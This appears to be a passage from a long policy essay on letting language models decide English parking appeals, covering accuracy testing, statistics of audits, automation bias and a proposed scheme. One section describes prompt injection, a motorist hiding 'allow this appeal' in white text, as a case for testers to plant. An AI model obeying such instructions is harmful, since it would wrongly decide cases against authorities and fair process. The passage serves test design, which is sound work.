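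The people affected then had to prove the mistake, usually with worse records than the organisation that made it. This happens on a small scale in English private car parks. Which?'s *The truth about car park cameras* describes drivers who visit twice but are charged for one long stay because the camera missed them leaving and coming back. One of the magazine's researchers, James Aitchison, received two such charges after dropping his partner at a station on consecutive days. He avoided paying by producing train ticket stubs and location data from his phone. An equally innocent driver who had switched off location tracking would have had a harder time.

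Most of the sums were also too small to fight over, so the errors didn't reach anyone who might have noticed a pattern. When someone did fight and win, the organisation could cancel that debt and leave the system as it was. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard Australian welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court in public, but the department didn't appeal or change the program. Robodebt continued for more than two years after that.

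An English council can do much the same when it stops contesting an appeal without giving a reason. The motorist gets her money back, but the rule that led to her fine stays in the software and can affect other drivers. A right to appeal to a human adjudicator won't correct a faulty program unless someone also has a duty to find everyone else affected by the fault. New York's MTA eventually did this when it cancelled all 3,800 tickets, including those of drivers who had never complained.

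## Testing whether a machine decides well enough

Most of the authorities that ran these systems couldn't say how often the systems were wrong, because they hadn't checked a random sample of ordinary cases. A tribunal could run such a check before letting a machine decide anything, but it would first need to know the right decision in each case, and lawyers often disagree about that.

### What counts as a correct decision

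The obvious test is to compare the machine's decisions with the tribunal's own past decisions, but those may contain mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, re-examined debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had given judgment because the defendant never replied. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, they found six with defects serious enough to rule it out, yet the court had granted all 92. A program that also granted all 92 would have matched the court perfectly while repeating those six errors.

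The researchers instead had three law students check each case separately against written guidelines, and took the majority view as correct. A parking tribunal could do the same with adjudicators. It would draw a random sample of past appeals, remove the outcomes and send each file to three adjudicators who had not seen it before. None would see the others' answers or the machine's.

*The Judge Variable* (2025), a study of how far outcomes depend on the judge, reports that recruiting judges to decide identical files has proved impractical, and used models trained on individual judges' past decisions instead. A parking tribunal could recruit them more easily because, outside London, its adjudicators already decide most cases on the documents, so nobody has to restage a hearing. At the invented price of £40 per file used earlier, three readings of each of 300 appeals would cost £36,000.

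The adjudicators' raw rate of agreement would make them look more consistent than they are. London motorists win about 27% of contested appeals, so two adjudicators who each allowed 27% of appeals at random would still agree 61% of the time (0.27 × 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.73). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two adjudicators agreed on 85% of files, kappa would be about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In Los Angeles, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 for five of the legal requirements, even though the students were mostly checking facts such as an address or a balance. Adjudicators may well agree less on questions such as whether leaves hid a sign.

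If all three adjudicators agree on a case, the tribunal can count any different answer from the machine as an error. If they split two to one, it can ask a fourth adjudicator. Suppose a fourth adjudicator sides with the majority in 70% of the split cases. A machine that sides with the majority equally often is doing about as well as a person. The tribunal should report results for clear and split cases separately, because otherwise a supplier could blame the split cases for errors the machine made in clear ones.

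The people who build the system must not see the test cases. The Los Angeles team developed its program on 20 cases and kept 168 for testing. A language model may also have learned from published tribunal decisions, so it is safer to test it on appeals decided after its release. Real files contain medical letters and home addresses, which is one reason to run the tests in a secure environment controlled by judges, like the one *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes.

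Pleas for leniency have no correct answer against which to mark a machine's decision. For decisions of this kind, Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* proposes assessing machines on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. A council could test sensitivity by changing one fact in a letter, such as whether the driver's father collapsed or only felt tired, and checking whether the machine's answer changes when it should.

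### Errors against the motorist and against the authority

A program that refused every contested appeal in London would agree with the adjudicators about 73% of the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, gives a similar example. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a program that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

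So a test has to count both the valid appeals a machine rejects and the invalid ones it allows. The table compares two hypothetical machines on 1,000 contested appeals, of which 270 should succeed.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Good appeals wrongly refused | 90 of 270 | 20 of 270 |
| Bad appeals wrongly allowed | 10 of 730 | 80 of 730 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 11% | 3% |

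Machine A would refuse a third of the motorists who have a good case, while Machine B would wrongly cancel more of the penalties owed to authorities. An authority that wrongly loses usually loses the amount of the penalty, but a motorist who wrongly loses and can't pay may end up owing several times as much. That is a reason to prefer Machine B, but how many wrongly cancelled penalties are worth one wrongful refusal is a value judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about the threshold at which a risk score counts as high. A tribunal shouldn't leave that choice to a supplier's default setting.

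A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose one appellant in 20 writes in poor English, and a machine gets 12% of their cases wrong but 1.5% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is still about 2%.

Worledge and colleagues tested their program for bias by replacing the defendant's name in 155 case files with names that suggest a particular race and sex, and running each file eight times. The program's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. But names are only one clue to who somebody is, and a program that checks dates and balances has fewer opportunities for bias than one that decides whom to believe. A parking tribunal could rewrite the same letter in fluent English, halting English and a chatbot's style, then compare the results.

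A consistent model can still be biased. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* compared models with people and found that the models were more consistent and gave fewer guilty verdicts (21% versus 49%). But the models shared people's bias against White defendants. A quick report of the alleged offence also made the models more inclined to believe the defendant was guilty, but hardly affected people.

### Language models and federal judges

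The best-known comparisons with real judges test whether a decision-maker follows the law when something else might sway the decision. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. (Eric Posner is the son of Richard Posner, who decided the Chicago parking case.) The task was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better.

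Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The defendant's good or bad qualities did sway the human judges at the margins, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Law students who had done the same task behaved more like GPT-4o.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case to compare a rule with a standard. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the design, which came from an earlier experiment on 61 federal judges. In the case, a court has to choose which state's law applies to an invented car accident. Wyoming's rule is to use the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard is to use the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute, which the researchers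 took to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law as the researchers understood it.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
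| The 61 judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Guessing between two possible answers would give 50%. But the judges were not necessarily guessing, or wrong 48% of the time, because a standard leaves them some freedom. Posner and Saran argue that what looks like a weakness in the judges is a strength, because human judges can depart from the law when following it would lead to a bad result.

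That explanation is only partly convincing. The judges in this experiment did not favour the more sympathetic party, so sympathy can't explain their answers. Posner said in his lecture that the judges also made some factual and legal errors. The 52% reflects both these errors and any deliberate departures from the law, and a tribunal would want to copy at most the deliberate departures.

### What strict rule-following shows

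In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) offer broader evidence from six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They gave short invented cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Telling them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

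Strictness is more appropriate for an adjudicator, who can't allow an appeal out of sympathy, than for a council, which is supposed to consider compelling reasons. If Katz and Zamir's results hold for parking, one sentence in the model's instructions could determine whether the fridge driver's plea about his father is decisive or has no effect. A council would have to test several wordings on the same letters to know how its system decides.

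The experiments also leave out much of what makes parking appeals difficult, because the researchers gave GPT-5 the facts, such as where the accident happened. An adjudicator has to decide whether there ever was a fridge, perhaps from one man's letter and an officer's five minutes of notes. A perfect score at applying the law to agreed facts is useful evidence that a machine can decide disputes about wrong hours or amounts, but weak evidence that it can decide who is telling the truth.

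Posner has other reasons for doubt. He noted that law students apply the law rigidly too, and asked his audience whether they would want students as judges. He also said that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. A tribunal can partly check this by changing a fact the model cites and running the case again. For example, if the model refuses an appeal because there is no delivery note, the tester adds one. If the model still refuses but gives a new reason, the tribunal shouldn't send either reason to a motorist as an explanation.

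Most of these models are now out of date. Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard* ranks newer ones on LegalBench, a benchmark of legal tasks. Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.6% and Gemini 4 Argon has 88.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 87.0%. So scores on this test have improved little in the past year, perhaps because some of its questions have disputed answers. Even a large improvement would be weak evidence that a model can decide parking disputes, such as those about loading bays.

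Newer research has moved on to standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares human and AI judgments of what is reasonable, and looks for systematic differences as well as overall agreement. In a parking test, two machines might each disagree with adjudicators in 5% of loading cases, one at random and the other because it always treats ten minutes as too long to unload. Their overall agreement would be the same, but only the second would rule against every driver who unloads slowly.

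In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the models came from different families and had different prompts. But models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share a mistake. That is a reason to keep the three human adjudicators in the test, even though three models would be far cheaper.

### Four minutes a case in Los Angeles

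A machine that decides better than judges on its own can still fail to improve their decisions when it advises them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the two as separate questions, and find that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The Los Angeles study is useful because it tested people alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same kind of small civil case.

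The court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt collection cases. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases, so the court's check is usually the only one. Staff lawyers have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that had ended in default judgment and found that 4% should have failed outright, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

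Their program uses GPT-4.1 to recommend whether a case meets each requirement, with links to the passages in the file that support the recommendation. They tested it on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training. Half of the comparison came from students with the program and half from students without it, working in separate rooms with a limit of ten minutes a case. The program raised the students' average accuracy on each requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds. Averaging the study's results over its seven requirements gives these figures:

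| Who checked the case | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student alone | 88% |
| Program alone | 93% |
| Student with the program | 94% |

Most of the gain therefore came from the program, and the students' extra point over the program alone could be due to chance. The students caught most of the program's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that students without the program had answered correctly, which is automation bias.

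Only 11 of the reviews involved the most serious kind of error, a defect that should have ended the claim. Students alone caught eight of these, and students with the program caught nine. The clearest improvement was in spotting claims for too much money. Students alone caught 11 of 18, and students with the program caught 17 of 18. The program also reduced false alarms. When students rejected a case because of the debtor's address, they were right about a third of the time on their own and 57% of the time with the program.

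Court staff have more experience than the students but less time, and they would use the program for months, long enough to become careless or to learn its weaknesses. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court. Their results so far are encouraging for checking documents, such as confirming that a parking payment matches a date and a plate. The results don't cover disputes about whom to believe, because the defendants had said nothing.

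The same model, GPT-4.1, scored 50% in *Silicon Formalism*, no better than chance, when choosing which state's law applied. Yet it found dates and balances well enough to make people more accurate. A tribunal can't infer from either result how well GPT-4.1 would decide parking appeals.

### What 300 cases without an error prove

If a machine decided all of London's roughly 43,200 appeals a year and got 2% wrong, it would make about 864 wrong decisions. To check whether its machine was that inaccurate, a tribunal might have adjudicators re-decide 300 of its cases blind. Suppose they find no errors.

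If the machine's true error rate is p, the chance that 300 random cases contain no error is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be about 0.2%. At 1% it would be about 5%, and at 0.5% about 22%. The clean audit therefore shows, with the conventional 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 432 wrong outcomes a year. A clean sample of n cases puts the limit at roughly 3/n, so the tribunal would need about 3,000 clean cases to show a rate below 0.1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

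The limit is much looser for the errors that matter most. If 27% of the 300 appeals deserve to succeed, only 81 of them can reveal a wrongful refusal. If the machine wrongly refuses none of those 81, the tribunal can conclude only that it refuses fewer than about 4% of good appeals. If one appellant in 20 writes in poor English, the sample has about 15 of them, and the machine could be wrong in as many as 18% of such cases even if it decides all 15 correctly. A tribunal can get better figures by deliberately sampling more of these cases, as long as it doesn't quote the result as an overall error rate.

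Adjudicators also make mistakes, so an audit can't measure an error rate lower than their own unless several of them read each file. The result applies only to the version of the system audited, so the tribunal has to start a new audit after the supplier changes the model.

### Invented cases, forged photographs and hidden instructions

Testing a machine on a random sample of past appeals is a poor way to predict how it will handle appeals from people who try to influence it or whose chatbots have misled them. The tribunal therefore also has to write some test cases.

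London appeals already include precedents invented by chatbots. IBTimes UK's *Drivers Using AI to Beat Parking Fines Exposed* quotes Chan, the chief adjudicator, on a man who cited a case to prove him wrong and threatened to sue in the High Court. Chan asked for a copy of the case and never heard back. A language model deciding the appeal might accept the citation, or invent a plausible account of the ruling. The Los Angeles program guards against its own inventions by using ordinary software to search the file for each quotation and discard any it can't find. A tribunal could similarly use software to look up every cited case in a database of real decisions.

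The tribunal should include both weak and strong test appeals that cite made-up precedents. A weak appeal shouldn't succeed because it cites one, but a motorist whose bank statement proves she paid shouldn't lose because her chatbot invented a case.

Forged photographs are harder to catch. The fridge driver could use an image editor to add leaves in front of the sign or to make a delivery note, and this takes less skill than it used to. An adjudicator may be no better than a model at spotting a good fake by eye, so testers should show both the same mixture of real and altered pictures. Checking pictures against other evidence, such as the officer's photographs from that afternoon or the payment company's records, is probably more reliable. The test should also include altered evidence from the authority, because a contractor paid by results may be tempted to forge it too.

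Language models, unlike human readers, may obey instructions that a motorist puts in an appeal, a weakness called prompt injection. For example, a motorist can write "allow this appeal" in white text on a white page, where an adjudicator would see only a blank space but the model may read the words. Passing the model only what is visible on the printed page would remove the hidden text, but not an instruction written openly in the letter. Testers can add such instructions to appeals that the machine has correctly refused and count how many it then allows.

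Open argument can steer a model too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that set out the facts and the legal issue, followed by one side's argument. A tribunal could run a similar test, keeping the facts fixed while it swaps a plain argument for a polished one. The outcome may legitimately change if the polished argument points out something the model had missed, but it shouldn't change if that argument only repeats the same points. The risk that polish alone changes the outcome is greater when a tribunal uses a commercially available model, because a claims company could test 50 versions of a letter on it before sending the one that works. A council could do the same with its replies.

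### Different answers to the same case

A tribunal can measure consistency by running each test case 20 times, rewording the letter and reordering the documents each time. Running an identical file twice isn't enough, because two motorists with the same excuse are unlikely to send identical letters.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how stable models are. Katz and Zamir found much less variation in models than in people. But Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes experiments in which Chen, a doctoral student, tested whether models could stand in for an ordinary reader of legal texts. Chen concluded that they are less stable than many people assume. Both findings may be right, since the tasks differed.

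The tribunal should again compare the machine with the adjudicators who re-decided the test files. If the machine changes its answer mainly in cases where they disagreed, its inconsistency is much like theirs. In cases that close, where the choice is nearly arbitrary, Posner would rather have a human make it than a language model, so that people can argue about the result. If the machine changes its answer in cases where all three adjudicators agreed, the tribunal has found a fault, even if the machine's majority answer over the 20 runs was correct, because the machine would decide a real motorist's case only once.

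## Choosing the human's part in review, audit and appeal

Even a machine that did well in such tests would decide some cases wrongly. Whether anyone corrected those mistakes would depend on when a person looked at the case and how much time they had. Suppose the fridge driver has appealed to a tribunal that uses a language model. The tribunal could use its adjudicators in any of five ways.

| Arrangement | Cost of people's time per 1,000 appeals | Errors it can catch | How it fails |
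|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides with a machine summary | £25,000 | Anything she notices in the file | She relies on a summary that leaves something out |
| A person approves each machine draft | £5,000 | Drafts that look wrong at a glance | Approval becomes a habit |
| The machine decides clear cases and passes on the rest | £16,000 | Errors in cases the machine finds difficult | Nobody sees its confident mistakes |
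| The machine decides all, with a human appeal on request | £8,000 | Errors that somebody contests | Most people don't contest |
| The machine decides all, and people audit samples | £2,000 | Errors that recur | One-off errors stand, and old cases may stay uncorrected |

The costs are invented and exclude the cost of the machine. They assume that an adjudicator's time costs £40 for a whole file, £25 if she has a summary and £5 if she only approves a draft. They also assume that the machine passes 40% of cases to a person, one motorist in five asks for a person, and auditors read one file in twenty. Without a machine, the 1,000 appeals would cost £40,000.

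### A person decides with a machine summary

If the summary of the fridge driver's letter mentions only the fridge and the phone call, an adjudicator who trusts the summary may never look at the photograph of the tree. She would then decide the case herself, but after considering only two of his three points.

*Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in British public services, describes a near miss of this kind. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described "something completely different". She noticed because she read it carefully. The interviewee said the client might otherwise not have got the right care plan. An adjudicator is less likely to sense that a summary is wrong, because she knows a motorist only from the file, whereas a social worker has usually met her client.

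Worledge and colleagues designed their Los Angeles program with this problem in mind. Earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that help people check the evidence can reduce this. Worledge and colleagues also suggest using AI for tasks where checking an answer takes less time than finding it. Searching payment records is one such task, because an adjudicator can confirm in seconds that a payment matches a plate. Summarizing a letter would save her little time, because she would still have to read the letter to be sure that nothing was missing, and letters in parking cases are seldom long.

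A tribunal would therefore gain more from a program that finds the right photograph and the relevant clause of the traffic order than from one that summarizes what the motorist wrote. The tribunal should also hide any recommended outcome until the adjudicator has reached her own decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list anchoring, the pull of the first answer or number a person sees, among the biases researchers have found in judges. With these precautions, this arrangement is the safest of the five but saves the least.

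### A person approves each machine draft

Approving drafts is much cheaper, and it lets an authority say that a person made every decision. Vos said in Sydney that he finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest problem in this area, because a machine produces advice far faster than a judge can check it. If a judge has 1,000 decisions in front of her, he said, economic and time pressures "will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations".

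Suppose 20 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong. Checking each draft for five minutes would take a judge 83 hours, more than two working weeks. If she approved them all unread, she would finish in an hour or two and still be right 98% of the time. A manager comparing approval rates would see little difference between her 100% and the 98.5% of a careful colleague who caught 15 of the 20 errors.

This problem gets worse as the machine improves, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. Bauer argues that under the EU's oversight rules, a regulator can see that an organisation has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she could still catch an error. In a study he cites, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made by 40 clinicians reading knee scans with AI assistance.

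The best-known critique of relying on such approval is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government. Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make it easier to adopt a faulty system and then blame front-line officials for its mistakes. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

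Research on officials is more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted it. This is good evidence against the idea that officials are especially deferential to computers. It is less reassuring about drafts, because people may also defer to a colleague's draft. Participants also made only a single decision, so the experiments don't test Vos's worry about what happens after many.

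People can also trust an algorithm too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, describes earlier experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was still more accurate than the human alternative. Reviewers who overrule good drafts and approve bad ones are worse than no reviewers. The same study cites research by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

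The Los Angeles students caught most of their program's mistakes, but they had an explicit checklist and more time than court staff get. Even so, students using the program were less accurate than the program alone (91% versus 93%) on one of the seven requirements, whether the creditor was asking for more than it had originally claimed.

Transport agencies have had worse results in ordinary use. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026) reports that a bus operator in Alameda, California, issued $110 tickets to legally parked cars that were away from a bus stop. The operator, like New York's MTA, said that staff were reviewing the tickets.

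Working conditions can also discourage disagreement. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a program that advises Dutch caseworkers on benefits. According to the public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. One participant pointed out that readers can't tell from the register how much time a caseworker has, or that she may have to justify each departure from Avola's advice in a report that quality assurance staff then check. A busy official who has to write a report only when she disagrees will agree more often than she should.

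An authority that still wants people to approve drafts can help them avoid relying too much on the machine. It can ask for the same short explanation whether they agree or disagree, and make them record their own answer before they see the machine's. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists such "cognitive forcing functions" among the design changes meant to reduce over-reliance. But when Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Forming an answer first also takes up most of the time that the draft was supposed to save.

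The authority also needs to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. That is easy to count, but it includes agreement with correct recommendations, which isn't bias. A more direct test is to slip in deliberately wrong drafts and count how many the reviewer stops, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners watch. If an officer approves half of the planted errors, the authority should stop telling motorists that a person decided their case.

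### The machine decides clear cases and passes on the rest

If the machine decides the clear cases and sends the rest to human reviewers, the reviewers have fewer cases and more time for each. But the machine also decides which cases are clear. It will send on the cases it classifies as difficult, but not the ones it wrongly classifies as clear. For example, a driver might appeal a fine by saying he was delivering a fridge in his hatchback. A model trained without any examples of tabletop fridges may classify the claim as obviously false and refuse the appeal.

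A partial remedy is to send adjudicators a random share of the supposedly clear cases, unmarked, among the difficult ones. Another is to let the machine allow an appeal when the records plainly support the motorist, but require a person to make every refusal. The worst result of a machine error would then be that the authority loses a penalty it was owed.

This one-way arrangement could save more work at the council stage than on appeal. London's adjudicators allow only about 27% of contested appeals, so a program that could only allow appeals would spare them at most about a quarter of their reading. Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* records that the council received 3,198 formal representations in 2024–25, cancelled 2,151 penalties as a result and rejected 929 representations. If those figures are typical, a program that could only cancel penalties might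 handle up to two thirds of formal representations.

The real share would be lower, because some of those cancellations must have depended on leniency or a judgement about evidence. People would also learn which documents produce an automatic cancellation, and some would forge them. The program should therefore cancel a penalty only if it can confirm the claim against records the motorist doesn't control, such as the payment company's. With that limit, the one-way arrangement seems the best first use of a machine in parking disputes.

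### The machine decides all, with a human appeal on request

Defenders of machine decisions mention the right to a human appeal more than any other safeguard, but appeals could leave most errors uncorrected. London's authorities issue about 9.5 million penalty notices a year. At a large, hypothetical error rate of 5%, 475,000 of those would be wrong. The tribunal allowed 19,625 appeals in 2024–25. Even if every one of those corrected a wrong notice, the tribunal would have corrected only about 4% of the wrong notices.

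This comparison is unfair to the present system, because councils correct many errors before anyone appeals. Southend cancelled 2,151 notices, while only 24 appeals ended in the motorist's favour, 17 of them because the council didn't contest. Dover District Council cancelled 430 notices after informal challenges, about 3.3% of those it issued, while motorists won only four or five appeals. At Dover's rate, London councils would cancel about 317,000 notices, though they may behave quite differently. If all of those notices were wrong, and all the successfully appealed ones too, about 138,000 of the 475,000 wrong notices would remain uncorrected. The true remainder would be larger, because councils cancel some notices out of leniency towards people who did break the rules.

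Most corrections therefore happen when a council officer reads a letter, the step councils have most reason to automate. If a machine took over that step and rejected more valid objections than officers do, the tribunal would have to correct the extra errors, but it would see only the cases of people who appealed.

Few people appeal. In Southend, drivers made 54 appeals in a year when the council rejected 929 formal objections, or about one for every 17. Many more people never object. Lincolnshire County Council issued 47,793 notices in 2025–26, and people paid 38,430, about 80%. There seems to be no English study of whether the people who pay differ in income, health or education from those who appeal. The closest evidence on innocent drivers is from Chicago, where they contested only 7% of mistaken tickets.

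Paying can be sensible even for someone with a fairly good case. London Tribunals charges appellants no fee, but an appeal still has a price, because the motorist loses her discount. If Camden Council rejects an early challenge, it gives the driver another 14 days to pay half. After that she risks the full amount. With a £70 penalty and a chance p of winning in the end, carrying on costs her on average

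(1 − p) × £70

and paying now costs £35. Carrying on is cheaper only if p is above 50%. If she values the time it will take at £20, she needs to be about 79% sure. A driver who thinks she is probably right will often do better to pay.

Appeal results are also a poor measure of how well the first decision-maker is doing. The share of London parking appeals that motorists won fell from 54.9% to 49.4% in a year. The Independent reports that London Councils called this a sign that boroughs were presenting better evidence and considering challenges better. That may be right, but the number of appeals rose that year, and the rate would also fall if more people with weak cases had started to appeal.

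One London adjudicator's decision doesn't bind another, so when a motorist wins an appeal over a hidden sign, the next driver caught by it has to win the argument again. Adjudicators also make mistakes. In 2024–25 they received 2,224 requests to review their tribunal's decisions and overturned 159, although they can review a decision only on narrow grounds.

A human appeal is still useful because it is the only one of these safeguards that individuals can use themselves. It can also be quick. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal completes a quarter of its cases within seven days and over 40% within 14, so a machine scheme that made people wait months for a human to decide their appeal would offer less than the existing tribunal does. But a right of appeal can't be the main defence against a machine's errors if most of the people affected will pay rather than appeal.

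### The machine decides all, and people audit samples

An audit can find errors in cases that nobody contested. Supporters of audits add that once an engineer has fixed a faulty program, the authority can search its records for everyone the error affected.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, builds a proposal for American agencies on this advantage. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records what an AI system is for, how the agency has tested and monitored it, and which version it used. A material change to the model would require a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. Since one evaluation can cover many decisions, he expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. In parking cases, a council would not deserve deference from judges if it chose its own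 auditor and kept the money from fines it had wrongly refused to cancel.

A central error, though, reaches everybody until someone notices it, so the size of the audit matters. If a machine decided all of London's appeals, it would handle about 830 a week. Suppose an update introduced a fault that affected 2% of them, or about 17 a week. If auditors checked ten randomly chosen cases a week, they would have an 18% chance of seeing an example in any given week. They would take five or six weeks on average to find one, and by then more than 90 people would have had a wrong decision. If they checked 100 cases a week, they would have about an 87% chance of seeing one in the first week. At £40 a file, the larger audit would cost £208,000 a year, compared with about £1.7 million for reading every appeal.

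Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone gets their money back. In Croydon, in south London, a High Court judge ordered the council to remove six low-traffic neighbourhoods, where it had been fining drivers £160 for passing through. The ruling concerned the schemes, so it affected every fine, much as a faulty line of code would. Downes (2026), in *Perry sitting on £6.5m of drivers’ cash from unlawful LTN fines*, reports that nine months later the council had refunded only 8.5% of the money. The council had the drivers' details when it fined them, but no deadline obliged it to use those details to issue refunds.

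Audits also do little about errors that follow no pattern. If an engineer has coded the hours of one bay wrongly, the tribunal can find everyone affected by searching for that bay, but it has no similar way to find the cases where a language model occasionally misjudges how much of a sign the leaves covered. If it has kept the files, it could run old cases through a corrected model and have a person look at those where the answer changes. Otherwise, an audit of 100 cases a week would reach only about an eighth of the one-off errors. The fridge driver would still need to appeal if his file wasn't sampled.

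### A specification for a low-stakes scheme

No single arrangement is good enough for a council that wants a machine to answer formal representations against a £70 penalty. Human appeals help people with unusual cases who are willing to persist, and audits help people who pay without objecting, as long as the audit includes their notices. The cheapest acceptable scheme probably combines appeals and audits, lets the machine cancel penalties freely, and restricts which representations it may refuse. The numbers below are starting points that a council should adjust after testing.

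1. The refusal letter opens by stating that a program made the decision and that nobody at the council has read the objection. It explains how to get a person to read it, and how often people who ask for this succeed. A motorist who knew that Southend cancels about two thirds of penalties after a formal objection might be less inclined to give up.

2. The letter answers every point the motorist made and sets out the facts behind each answer. The driver with the old number plate would read that the council had found no payment for her present plate, and could see at once what had gone wrong.

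3. Anyone can have a free human rehearing by ticking a box, without giving a reason. An officer reads the original file without seeing the machine's answer and replies within 14 days. The officer can also cancel the penalty for compelling reasons. The right to appeal to an adjudicator stays as it is.

4. The council suspends the case until the officer has replied and any appeal is over. It adds no charges, registers no debt and sends no bailiffs. The half-price offer also stays open until 14 days after the officer's reply, so asking for a person costs the motorist nothing.

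5. The program passes a case to an officer before any refusal if the letter mentions illness or disability, asks for leniency, or gives an account that the council would have to disbelieve. It does the same if the owner has several open penalties, if the motorist has sent evidence that the program can't read, or if repeated runs produce different answers. The fridge driver's letter would meet at least two of these conditions.

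6. People outside the parking department re-decide 100 randomly chosen machine decisions a week, without seeing the outcomes, and check a separate sample of notices that motorists paid without objecting. They publish the results. When an audit or an appeal reveals a fault that could affect others, the council has three months to find those people and refund them, whether or not they have complained.

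7. The program stops issuing refusals if auditors find nine or more wrong decisions in any four-week block of 400. If the true error rate were an acceptable 1%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of blocks, or once every four years or so. If the rate had risen to 3%, the rule would catch it within the first block about 85% of the time. The program also stops if the supplier changes the model before anyone has tested the new version, or if human rehearings regularly miss their deadline.

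The chief adjudicator would be better suited than anyone at the council to control the switch, although the tribunal would need new powers and some extra staff.

A switch is also useless if nobody is left to do the work when the machine stops. Southend receives about 60 formal representations a week. At 15 minutes each, an invented but plausible figure, they take about 800 hours a year, or roughly half of one officer's job. Such a council could easily keep someone able to take over, but it would save very little by automating, and an audit of 100 cases a week would exceed its workload. The specification therefore makes financial sense only for a program that many councils share. Those councils would have to agree in advance how many trained officers each will keep, and go on paying them in years when the machine works well.
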